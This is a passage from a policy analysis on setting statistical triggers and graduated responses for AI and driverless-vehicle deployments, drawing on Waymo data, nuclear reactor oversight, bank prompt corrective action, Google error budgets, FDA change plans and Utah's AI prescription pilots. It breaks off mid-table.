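*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly matters for a 20 percent improvement, because the safer fleet would still have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, enough for the bell curve to work well. It does matter for bigger improvements. If automated cars caused 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula in *Driving to Safety* would require only 177 million miles at 80 percent power, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs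 275 million. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles, allowing up to two deaths.

A very safe fleet can therefore demonstrate its safety in far fewer than the often-cited 11 billion miles, but doing so still takes a long time. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, but it had not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it published no separate comparison for them.

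Test driving alone could not show before release whether autonomous vehicles were safe, so Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change with the results.

### Looking again and again

The large fleet has a 1.7 percent chance of a false alarm at each monthly check, so over twelve checks a year it has about a 19 percent chance of at least one.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organizers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had analyzed results along the way, but most had no rule for when to stop. Pocock then calculated what happens when researchers repeatedly apply a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate to accumulating data on two equally good treatments. With five looks, the chance of at least one false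 alarm is 14 percent. With ten it is 19 percent, and with 20 it is 25 percent. (Separate data at each look would make this worse, about 40 percent after ten looks, but accumulating results overlap.)

Repeated looks at the data require a stricter standard at each look. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent, the significance level at each look must be 1.58 percent for five looks, or 1.06 percent for ten. Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and final analysis, the difference between them was significant at the 5 percent level but not at 1.58 percent, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. The adjustment works only if researchers decide the number of looks beforehand.

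A monthly trigger also ignores information from earlier months. Three months in a row with 13 or 14 incidents would suggest a problem in the large fleet, but none reaches the threshold of 15. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, catches such patterns by keeping a running total. Each month the city adds the new count and subtracts a fixed allowance, which lies between the normal average and the average it wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, the city resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set limit.

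For the small fleet, the allowance could be 1 and the limit 5:

| Month | Incidents | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 + 1 − 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 1 | 5 (alarm) |

No month had 4 incidents, so the simple trigger would not have fired. With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about every 102 months and takes 8.4 months on average to detect a doubling. The simple trigger has a similar false alarm rate, one every 110 months, but takes 12.7 months to detect a doubling. The chart cuts the detection time by about a third, which is useful, but eight months is still slow.

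CUSUM charts come from manufacturing, and hospitals often use them to follow surgeons' results. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares a CUSUM chart with a fixed limit on single measurements. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM takes about 10 measurements and the fixed limit takes 44. For a shift of three standard deviations, the fixed limit is slightly faster, taking 2.0 measurements rather than 2.6, so factories often run both. A city could likewise use a fixed monthly trigger to detect sudden failures and a CUSUM to detect slow declines.

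The chapter also describes a head start for a process that has just restarted after a repair. The operator sets the running total to half the limit instead of zero. If the repair has failed, the chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after 6.4 measurements instead of 10.4, and false alarms become only slightly more frequent. This would suit a fleet that has just received a software fix.

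A sequential test is better suited to deciding whether a fleet may expand. The method, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, compares two stated rates, here 0.8 and 1.6 incidents per million miles. The city keeps a score that starts at zero. Each incident adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, because one rate is twice the other), and each million miles subtracts 0.8, the difference between the rates. If the city accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing a doubling, it keeps counting until the score reaches 2.89 or falls to −2.25. It concludes that the rate is 1.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

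Ten incidents in 5 million miles give a score of 6.9 − 4.0 = 2.9, which triggers an alarm. Three incidents in 6 million miles give 2.1 − 4.8 = −2.7, which clears the fleet. The test takes about 8 million miles on average if the true rate is either of the two being tested. The limits already account for constant checking, so they need no further adjustment.

The drawback is that the test has no fixed end. It takes longest when the true rate lies between the two stated ones, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this is one reason clinical trials have rarely adopted it. A permit that uses the test should set a maximum mileage and state what happens if the score is still between the limits at that point.

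Analysts who monitor vaccine safety use a version of the test that doesn't require them to guess the size of the increase. At each look, it compares the normal rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best. This flexibility would produce more false alarms, so analysts calculate a suitable limit in advance from the planned number of looks and the data they expect at each, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests of this kind that compared illness after vaccination with background rates.

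*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points to a weakness in most of these methods, which assume that data from earlier looks will not change. Crash records do change, for instance when someone reports an injury weeks later. A permit should specify whether a late correction can trigger or cancel an alarm.

### Which baseline to use

All these calculations need a normal rate, such as the 0.8 in the examples. It can come from human performance, the system's past performance or an absolute limit.

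The public can use a human baseline to judge whether replacing people with the system prevents harm, but the baseline depends on which people it covers. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a fleet with a rate of 3 would be worse than human drivers in the first two cities and much better in the third. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo chose it to measure how its cars affect current road safety, and says a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable but the mileage data for one are lacking.

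The threshold and the fleet's crash rate must also use the same units. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's figures count its crashed vehicles, so a regulator who compared them with 1.9 would make a fleet that matched the average driver look about 70 percent worse. Waymo also raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32 percent that are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77.

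Driverless fleets have the opposite problem, because they report even trivial contact. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), first removes duplicate records and incidents that were not real automated crashes on public roads, which eliminates about a quarter of the reported crashes. It then keeps only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. This can show where driverless cars have unusual trouble, but it can't supply a threshold because it gives no crash rates.

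Even a perfectly matched human baseline gives poor warning of declining safety in a system that is much safer than people. Waymo's injury-crash rate could rise more than fivefold before it reached the human rate. A trigger based on the company's own past performance would take effect far sooner.

That baseline can also drift. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through health records, once tested its methods on an older whooping-cough vaccine known to cause more seizures than its replacement. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the older vaccine appeared safer. Recorded seizure rates had changed over the years, most likely because data collection had improved, which made comparisons across time misleading. Similarly, a company that installs better crash sensors could trigger limits on its own deployment simply because it records more crashes.

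If the baseline moves forward every year, a slow decline in safety can escape notice. A rule that allows a 20 percent rise over the previous year would never be triggered by an incident rate that rose 10 percent a year, though the rate would double in just over seven years. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline to one period and changing it only after a review. Setting each company's baseline from its own past also gives the safest company the strictest trigger, which is a reason to use such baselines to start reviews rather than to impose penalties.

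An absolute limit avoids both moving baselines and comparisons between companies. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Someone still has to justify the numbers, and a very strict limit may be impossible to check from experience. By the rule of three, confirming US aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight-hours with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight-hours without a failure.

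For a driverless fleet, it makes sense to use a human or absolute baseline to decide whether the cars should be on the road, and the fleet's own record to detect when something has gone wrong. The human baseline needs updating. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a threshold based on the 1994 rate would have been far too lenient by 2013.

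### Acting before the evidence is complete

In its first month, the small fleet might have one incident in a million miles. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate would run from 0.03 to 5.6 incidents per million miles, so the data would fit both a very safe fleet and one seven times worse than normal. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, because the city will do nothing if it acts only on proof of danger, and the company cannot expand if it has to prove safety.

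Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence. They regard AI as part of a complex system, in which a fault in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it. Full information about such a fault may come too late to be useful, as in the Collingridge dilemma. They compare this to a pandemic, where closing borders does the most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is. They suggest, for example, that regulators might tighten a safety standard when interim results from attacks on a model reveal dangerous abilities, before the final results are in.

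Kolt and colleagues defend precaution against the usual objection that it fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology to avoid harms that may never happen. They argue that when a harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies it, while the burdens of acting early, such as an extra safeguard, often only add up. They would therefore look at how closely a system connects to others and whether its failures could cascade.

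Lowering the large fleet's trigger from 15 to 12 raises the chance of catching a doubling from 63 to 87 percent, but it also raises false alarms from one in about five years to more than one a year. If the rate doubles in one month out of 50, the lower trigger is worth having only if missing a bad month does at least 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a taxi fleet, where a bad month means eight extra incidents, the lower trigger might be justified for starting a review but probably not for a shutdown. Missing a fault that could spread through a power grid could easily do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm.

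The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the harm from early action adds up but does not compound. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which cars only 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020 and improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035. In that scenario, the cars would save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. If early use makes later cars safer, a false alarm that stops deployment also delays every later improvement, and that harm compounds too. The estimate depends on the assumed improvement, though, and a freeze of a few months would do much less harm than a long ban. False alarms also do harm that is hard to put into a formula, because after several of them people stop taking the alarm seriously.

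Kolt and colleagues don't propose a number, and leave applying their principles in specific settings to future work. They also see advantages in open-ended standards that let a regulator act without specifying in advance what information will trigger action, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything a complex system might do. This conflicts with the case for fixing thresholds before money is at stake. A permit could set numerical triggers for the harms a city can count. It could also let the regulator act on unforeseen dangers, provided the regulator publishes its reasons and the restriction expires unless evidence supports renewing it.

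## Choosing what happens when a threshold is crossed

A regulator who sets a threshold has to decide at the same time what happens when it is crossed, because the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A false alarm that starts an inquiry takes a few days of staff time, while one that grounds a fleet strands passengers and may ruin the operator. Using several thresholds, each with a stronger response, means the regulator doesn't have to choose between a sensitive alarm and a forceful response.

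### From inquiry to withdrawal

| Response | What happens | Evidence it needs | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The operator explains the figures | One unusual month | A few days of staff time |
| Full review | Investigators look for a cause in the raw logs | A clear rise, or one severe event | Weeks of work |
| Recalibration | The operator changes the system, or the regulator corrects the indicator | A likely cause | The change may bring new faults |
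| Freeze | Deployment stays at its current scale | A rise that chance seldom produces | Delayed growth |
| Cutback | The operator removes vehicles, places or tasks | Strong evidence, or a known fault in one setting | Lost service while it lasts |
| Withdrawal | The system stops operating | Good reason to think the operator can't make it safe enough | Customers and engineers leave and may not return |

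For the large fleet, which normally averages 8 incidents a month, 12 incidents in a month could trigger an inquiry, 15 a freeze and 18 a cutback. Chance alone would then trigger an inquiry more than once a year, but a cutback only about once in 50 years.

The most severe events are too rare for their counts to measure safety well. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and is as safe as American drivers were in 2013 would have about one death every nine months, so a single death is weak evidence about its death rate. But investigators might find from the crash logs that the software failed to detect a pedestrian in heavy rain, a fault that is likely to recur. A permit should require a full review after any death, because the findings may justify a limit even when the statistics alone do not.

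Knowing the cause also allows a narrower limit. If the fleet that had trouble around roadworks avoided them, it would have nearly a quarter fewer incidents while losing a twentieth of its service. Halving the fleet would prevent more incidents, but it would remove half the service and half the data that could show whether a repair had worked.

It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when the harm would be permanent and the restriction temporary, because a regulator can lift a mistaken freeze within a week but can't undo a death or the leak of a patient's records. Withdrawal is harder to reverse than a freeze, because a company that has sold its cars and laid off its engineers can't resume service when the order ends. A suspension with a set review date gives the same immediate protection and leaves the company able to resume service.

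The regulator also has to consider what people will use instead. If Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles tripled, a fleet driving 10 million miles a month would have about 20 injury crashes a month. If the city grounded the fleet and human drivers covered the same miles at their benchmark rate of 3.77, they would have about 38. A tripling is alarming enough to justify a freeze and an urgent search for the cause, but grounding the fleet could lead to more injuries than it prevented.

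### Which deployments an operator can scale back

Hosted AI services are the easiest to restrict. The developer runs the model on computers it controls, so it can cap customer requests, remove a tool such as file deletion, or go back to an earlier version within hours. The main burden falls on customers who have built the service into their own products. A fleet operator can call its cars back almost as quickly, provided they can stop somewhere safe.

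Even a complete shutdown doesn't undo what a system has already done. If a city switches off an AI system that wrongly rejected benefit claims, the people it rejected still don't have their benefits. For systems like this, the response should include reopening past decisions.

A developer cannot scale back a model after publishing its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using the model, change it and share copies. The developer can stop offering downloads, and companies that host the model for others can remove it, but private copies will still work. The developer also cannot measure how much people use those copies, so it cannot calculate a rate of harm.

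Triggers are of little use once a model's weights are published, so nearly all the protection has to come from the decision whether to publish them. Evidence from a hosted version can inform that decision, though it won't cover what people do after removing the model's safeguards. A bad safety record after publication can still lead the developer to withhold the next model.

### Nuclear reactors: colors and columns

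The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a graduated scheme, the Reactor Oversight Process, since 2000. The NRC combines inspectors' findings with performance indicators that plants report every quarter, and gives each result a color. Green means very low safety significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high.

One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns over the past four quarters for every 7,000 hours that the reactor was running, roughly a typical year's operation. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, the indicator turns White above 3.0, Yellow above 6.0 and Red above 25.0. The colors then determine the plant's place in a table called the Action Matrix. The NRC (2026) sets out the current version, in force since May:

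| Column | What puts a plant there | Shutdown rate that would do it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green results | 3.0 or less | Normal inspections |
| 2 | White results | Above 3.0 | The company looks for the cause, and inspectors check its analysis |
| 3 | One Yellow | Above 6.0 | The company also examines its safety culture, and the NRC assesses how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | Above 25.0 | Outside safety assessment, broad inspection, written commitments, and possible orders up to a shutdown |
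| 5 | The NRC loses confidence that the company can or will protect the public | None | Shutdown order |

The number of hours a plant runs can determine its rating. Three shutdowns in 7,000 hours give a rate of 3.0, which is still Green, but three in 6,000 hours give 3.5, which is White. This happened to the Callaway plant in Missouri. GlobalSpec reports that it moved to Column 2 after three unplanned shutdowns in 2020, when it ran for fewer hours than normal.

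Some White results will be due to chance. If each of 95 reactors averaged one unplanned shutdown per 7,000 hours, about two would have four or more in a typical year. The NRC can tolerate this because the response is only an extra inspection. Reaching Red on this indicator would take a shutdown about every 12 days of operation, so the severe columns depend mostly on other indicators and on what inspectors find. Some indicators have no Yellow or Red threshold because the NRC could not tie them directly to data on risk.

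A plant can't leave a column just because its numbers improve. If an indicator returns to Green before the required inspection, the NRC opens a finding of the original color so that the case stays active until inspectors are satisfied. This helps because any count over a moving period can fall as old events drop out of it, even if the fault remains.

### What the NRC changed in 2026

Until this year, three White results in one area of performance also put a plant in Column 3. After an executive order directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens, its staff proposed dropping this rule and excluding from the Action Matrix any White finding that the company itself had identified (NRC, *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2025). The commissioners approved both changes in January (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026), and the NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-022*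 (2026) put them into effect on May 14.

The change for self-identified problems seems reasonable because a company that looks for faults should not fare worse than one that doesn't, and inspectors still check the repair. But it also gives companies a reason to claim that a problem was "self-identified", and the commissioners told staff to define the term clearly.

The case for no longer adding up White results is weaker. Staff pointed out that no plant had reached Column 3 that way in ten years, so the change was unlikely to hide a decline. By the same reasoning, the old rule had placed almost no burden on the industry. Several mild warnings together can also be strong evidence. If ten independent measures each had a 2 percent chance of turning White by luck in a given year, a plant would have at least one White in 18 percent of years, but three or more in fewer than one year in a thousand.

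In March the NRC also approved changes that will cut normal inspection hours by an estimated 38 percent. It explained that reactors have become safer since 2000 and that some areas take a lot of inspection time but produce few findings. It praised plants' practices in emergency preparedness, radiation protection and security. Yet NRC inspections in those three areas produced 35 percent of the 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024. That is only about three a year, so "few" is fair, but fewer inspections will make it harder to tell whether a plant has few findings because it is safer or because inspectors visit it less.

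The industry wants to remove indicators too. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, argues in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) that the NRC should stop counting shutdowns with complications separately, because the general indicator already includes them and inspectors follow up every unplanned shutdown. But the separate indicator turns White at two complicated shutdowns in a year, whereas the general one needs four shutdowns of any kind in a typical year, so dropping the separate indicator would remove the earlier threshold for the more serious events. The NRC received the proposal in April and will review indicators case by case, according to its *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026).

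### Banks: a limit on growth

The closest established parallel to a freeze on AI deployment is prompt corrective action, which the US Congress created in 1991 after hundreds of savings institutions had failed. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section requires regulators to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund. Congress had reason to doubt that regulators would do this without being required to. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reviewed 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37.

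Regulators sort banks into five categories by capital, and a bank that fails any one ratio drops to the lower category. The table gives two of the main ratios as they stood in 2011:

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of average total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
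| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Plan to restore capital, limit on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Tighter restrictions, which can include dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Same test | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Under the U.S. Code, an undercapitalized bank may not let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next unless its regulator has accepted its plan to restore capital, the growth fits that plan, and its equity ratio is rising fast enough. The restriction suits the problem because growth without new capital lowers the ratio. A bank with $1 billion in assets and $35 million in core capital has a ratio of 3.5 percent. If it grew to $1.2 billion without raising capital, its ratio would fall to 2.9 percent and it would drop to the next category down.

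The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the scheme's first serious test. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the official list of problem banks, and 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund, leaving only 30 open and out of trouble.

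Another 25 banks failed without entering the three categories. Their median loss to the fund was 29.1 percent of assets, compared with 27.7 percent for the banks that had been through the process. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The main reason was that capital is a lagging indicator. Borrowers stop paying first, and the bank's capital falls only when it records the losses. Nearly half the banks failed after two quarters or less in the undercapitalized range, which left little time for any plan to work. GAO had called capital a lagging indicator in a 2007 review, before the crisis showed how much this mattered.

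The mandatory response was tied to a late indicator, although better, earlier warnings were available. In GAO's model, a typical bank had about a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year, and an increase of one standard deviation in overdue and other bad loans raised this to 7.8 percent. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5 percent had been on a regulators' watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But nothing obliged regulators to act on these warnings, and among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days.

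These results don't prove that mandatory action is useless. The 25 banks that bypassed the process were generally larger and may have held more capital, so they make an imperfect comparison group. The figures also can't count banks that raised capital to stay out of the lower categories. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, told GAO that the process did lead banks to do this. They also said that the 90-day rule gave them time to prepare sales and brought higher bids for failed banks. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review involving the banking regulators' inspectors general, likewise concluded that regulators had applied the process properly and that the speed of the crash and the process's reliance on capital had limited its effectiveness.

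GAO surveyed 29 specialists, 23 of whom wanted to modify the scheme. Their three leading options were to build each bank's risks into the capital categories, to raise all the capital thresholds, and to add a trigger based on something other than capital. Higher thresholds would give earlier warning, but they would still rely on a lagging indicator and would apply to more healthy banks. Of the 28 who answered a question about a trigger based on loan quality, 26 thought it would help. GAO recommended that regulators consider all three options, with an emphasis on new triggers that would require early and forceful action. The FDIC agreed to consider changes but worried that triggers unrelated to capital would have unintended consequences.

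Regulators have since raised some of the ratios (eCFR, *Prompt Corrective Action*, 2013), but the categories still depend on capital. An industry group also complained to GAO that the scheme makes banks preserve capital in a downturn, when they most need to use it. Counter-cyclical buffers are meant to address this problem.

For a taxi fleet, the equivalent mistake would be to require a freeze after injury crashes but let the company decide how to respond to hard stops and near misses. Those leading indicators should also trigger a mandatory response, even if it is only an inquiry with a deadline.

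### Software: a budget for failures

Google's reliability engineers use a simpler scheme, which limits changes to a service instead of its size. They set a target for how often the service should work, and the gap between that target and 100 percent is its error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service with a target of 99.9 percent. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000 errors.

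If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and top-priority repairs. The freeze lasts until the service meets its target again. Any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget, here 200 errors, requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority action to fix the cause. Thurgood notes that changes cause roughly 70 percent of Google's outages, so a freeze on changes addresses their most common cause.

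Suppose the game gets 250,000 requests a week and has 300, 250, 150 and 350 errors in its first four weeks. The total is 1,050, so releases stop. In the fifth week it has 100 errors. The first week's 300 drop out of the count, the total falls to 850, and releases resume. The team may have fixed the fault, or it may just have waited for the first week to drop out. Keeping the case open until an inspection, as the NRC does, would settle which it was.

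The budget can also be smaller than it looks. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a service with the same target that loses half its budget to routine background errors. Over a million requests, this leaves only 500 errors for unexpected problems.

The exception for repairs is worth copying, because a freeze on a driverless fleet that also blocked software updates would keep the dangerous version on the road. The budget transfers less well because, like any rate threshold, it allows more failures as use grows. That is acceptable in a game, but where errors cause injuries, the total number of failures also needs a cap.

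### Automatic rules and judgment

All three schemes combine fixed responses with human decisions:

| | Reactors | Banks | Google's example policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by rule | Follow-up inspection | Limit on growth, capital plan, deadline for closure | Release freeze |
| Left to judgment | Most orders, including a shutdown | Action on warnings other than capital | How much extra work goes into reliability, depending on the cause |
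| How the operator can object | It can appeal a finding, which counts in the meantime | It can have a hearing before a regulator downgrades it for unsafe practices | It can take a dispute to the chief technology officer |
| What discourages inaction | Cases stay open until inspectors are satisfied, and staff report departures from the matrix | A legal duty to act | A written policy that the team accepted beforehand |

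Automatic rules are most useful where officials will face pressure to wait. Banking regulators told GAO that the law helped state officials close failing banks despite strong pressure to give the banks more time. An official who can point to a legal duty doesn't have to defend the decision as a personal one. Discretion is more useful where an alarm may be false or the best remedy depends on the cause, but it becomes riskier as the operator grows. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get help or extra time, and a city that depends on one taxi company could end up treating it the same way.

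A reasonable compromise is to make the mild responses automatic and require a person to decide on the severe ones by a deadline. In the taxi permit, 12 incidents in a month would require the company to explain them within two weeks. Fifteen would automatically freeze the fleet. At 18, a named official would have five days to order a cutback or publish reasons for not doing so. If the official did neither, the cutback would take effect. Officials would still need a general power, such as California's power to suspend a driverless-car permit, to act sooner on dangers that no indicator covers.

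The exception to the 90-day rule for banks is a good model for allowing departures from a preset response. A critically undercapitalized bank can stay open past 90 days only if its main regulator and the FDIC agree and document why another course would serve the law's purpose better. Regulators can therefore be lenient, but doing so takes more work than following the rule and leaves a record that auditors can check.

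If an appeal paused the response, every company would appeal, and the fleet could keep growing for months. The NRC keeps counting a finding until its staff notify the company in writing of a change. This rule is fair for an inspection or a freeze, where a company restricted by mistake loses some time. But a withdrawal can destroy the business before anyone hears the case, so the company should get a quick hearing, with a temporary suspension to protect the public until then. Someone other than the official who made the decision should hear the appeal. Google's arrangement falls short because the chief technology officer is also responsible for releasing new products, though this matters less for a game.

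### Recalibrating without lowering the standard

Once investigators have found a cause, the operator has to be able to fix it quickly, which is difficult with medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and an AI system that reads scans might need retraining whenever hospitals buy new scanners.

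In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve certain changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and install them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time, as long as it follows the agreed methods and the device keeps its intended use.

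Suppose a scan reader found 92 percent of tumors when the FDA approved it, but monitoring shows that it finds only 86 percent at hospitals with a new type of scanner. The scan reader's plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from those scanners. If the new version finds at least 90 percent of tumors in test images that the engineers have never used, the manufacturer can release it to the hospitals without a separate FDA review. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to improve it or ask for that review.

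This kind of recalibration changes the system but keeps the standard fixed. The manufacturer proposed the 90 percent requirement before it knew how any retrained version would perform, so it can't choose a figure to suit the new version. It could still keep retraining and testing until a version passes by luck. If each inadequate version had a 5 percent chance of passing, ten attempts would give about a 40 percent chance that at least one did. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images for each. A plan also covers only the changes that somebody foresaw, so an unfamiliar fault will still need an ordinary review.

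Changing the threshold itself is more dangerous. Suppose a fleet has 16 incidents in a month, crossing its threshold of 15. The company may argue that the threshold was too low, and it could be right. If winter weather raises the normal monthly average from 8 incidents to 11, a crossing in January is much weaker evidence of a fault. But a company will look hard for such explanations only after a crossing. If the regulator raised the threshold by 20 percent after each crossing, four crossings would roughly double it.

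The regulator can reduce this risk by completing the original response first and applying any new threshold only to later months. It should test the company's explanation on data from before the crossing. If winter is the cause, earlier winters should also have had more incidents than other seasons. In that case, the regulator should lower the summer threshold when it raises the winter one. People who aren't responsible for the fleet's growth should decide whether to change the threshold.

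Regular reviews are also better than waiting for complaints. No company will complain that its threshold is too lenient, so a regulator that reconsiders thresholds only when companies object will hear only arguments for loosening them. An annual review would cover thresholds that nobody crossed, and the regulator could tighten any that had become too easy to meet.

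## Expanding in steps and lifting a limit

A regulator needs rules for when to end a freeze on a deployment and when to let a new system expand beyond its first users. In both cases, the operator has to provide evidence, and the regulator has to decide how much growth that evidence justifies.

### Completing cases and meeting a standard

The simplest rule requires the operator to complete a set number of cases. California's minimum test mileages for driverless cars are one example. A minimum guarantees some evidence to look at, but a system that completes 250 cases meets a 250-case minimum whether it got 200 or all of them right. A performance standard also sets how good the results have to be.

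The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy oversees two pilots in which AI systems renew prescriptions. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a New York startup, relaxes doctors' supervision after a set number of cases and doesn't state a score that the system has to reach. The agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, does set a score. Legion's system meets it if doctors agree with the system on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

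That allows four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Chance has a large effect on which systems pass:

| True rate of agreement with doctors | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |

A system with a true rate of 98 percent would pass the first stage almost half the time but would nearly always fail the second. A system at exactly 99 percent would fail the second stage more than half the time, so a company needs a true rate well above the standard to be confident of passing.

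### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and a licensing agency can together set aside particular state rules for one company for a limited time, so that the state can see how a product performs before changing the law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic, including a 12-month duration. Despite its title, all the parties had signed the agreement by October 24, 2025. The pilot began in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and the state announced it in January.

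To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. Doctronic's system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If everything fits its guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the request to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners, but the state has since removed two.

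Doctors supervise the system less closely over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The company also analyzes escalated cases every quarter and overall performance every year.

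Published accounts differ on two of these details. The agreement originally set the first phase at 250 patients in total, while some accounts give 250 cases for each class of drug. The state has since changed the original rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the agreement, doctors review every decision in the second phase and sampling begins only in the third, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase.

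Counting each group separately is an improvement. Only five of the original 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had asked for every drug equally often, the first 250 cases would have included six or seven from that class, and seven cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of one in three. If the new groups match the nine classes in the original list, the whole list will leave the first phase only after 2,250 prescriptions have been reviewed.

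The agreement also lists benchmarks, including the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. The office therefore has to judge whether the system has done well enough, and Doctronic can't know in advance what would count as failing. A minimum approval rate would be a bad pass mark because it would reward a less cautious system.

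Utah's later pilots have clearer standards. One of them lets an AI system from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
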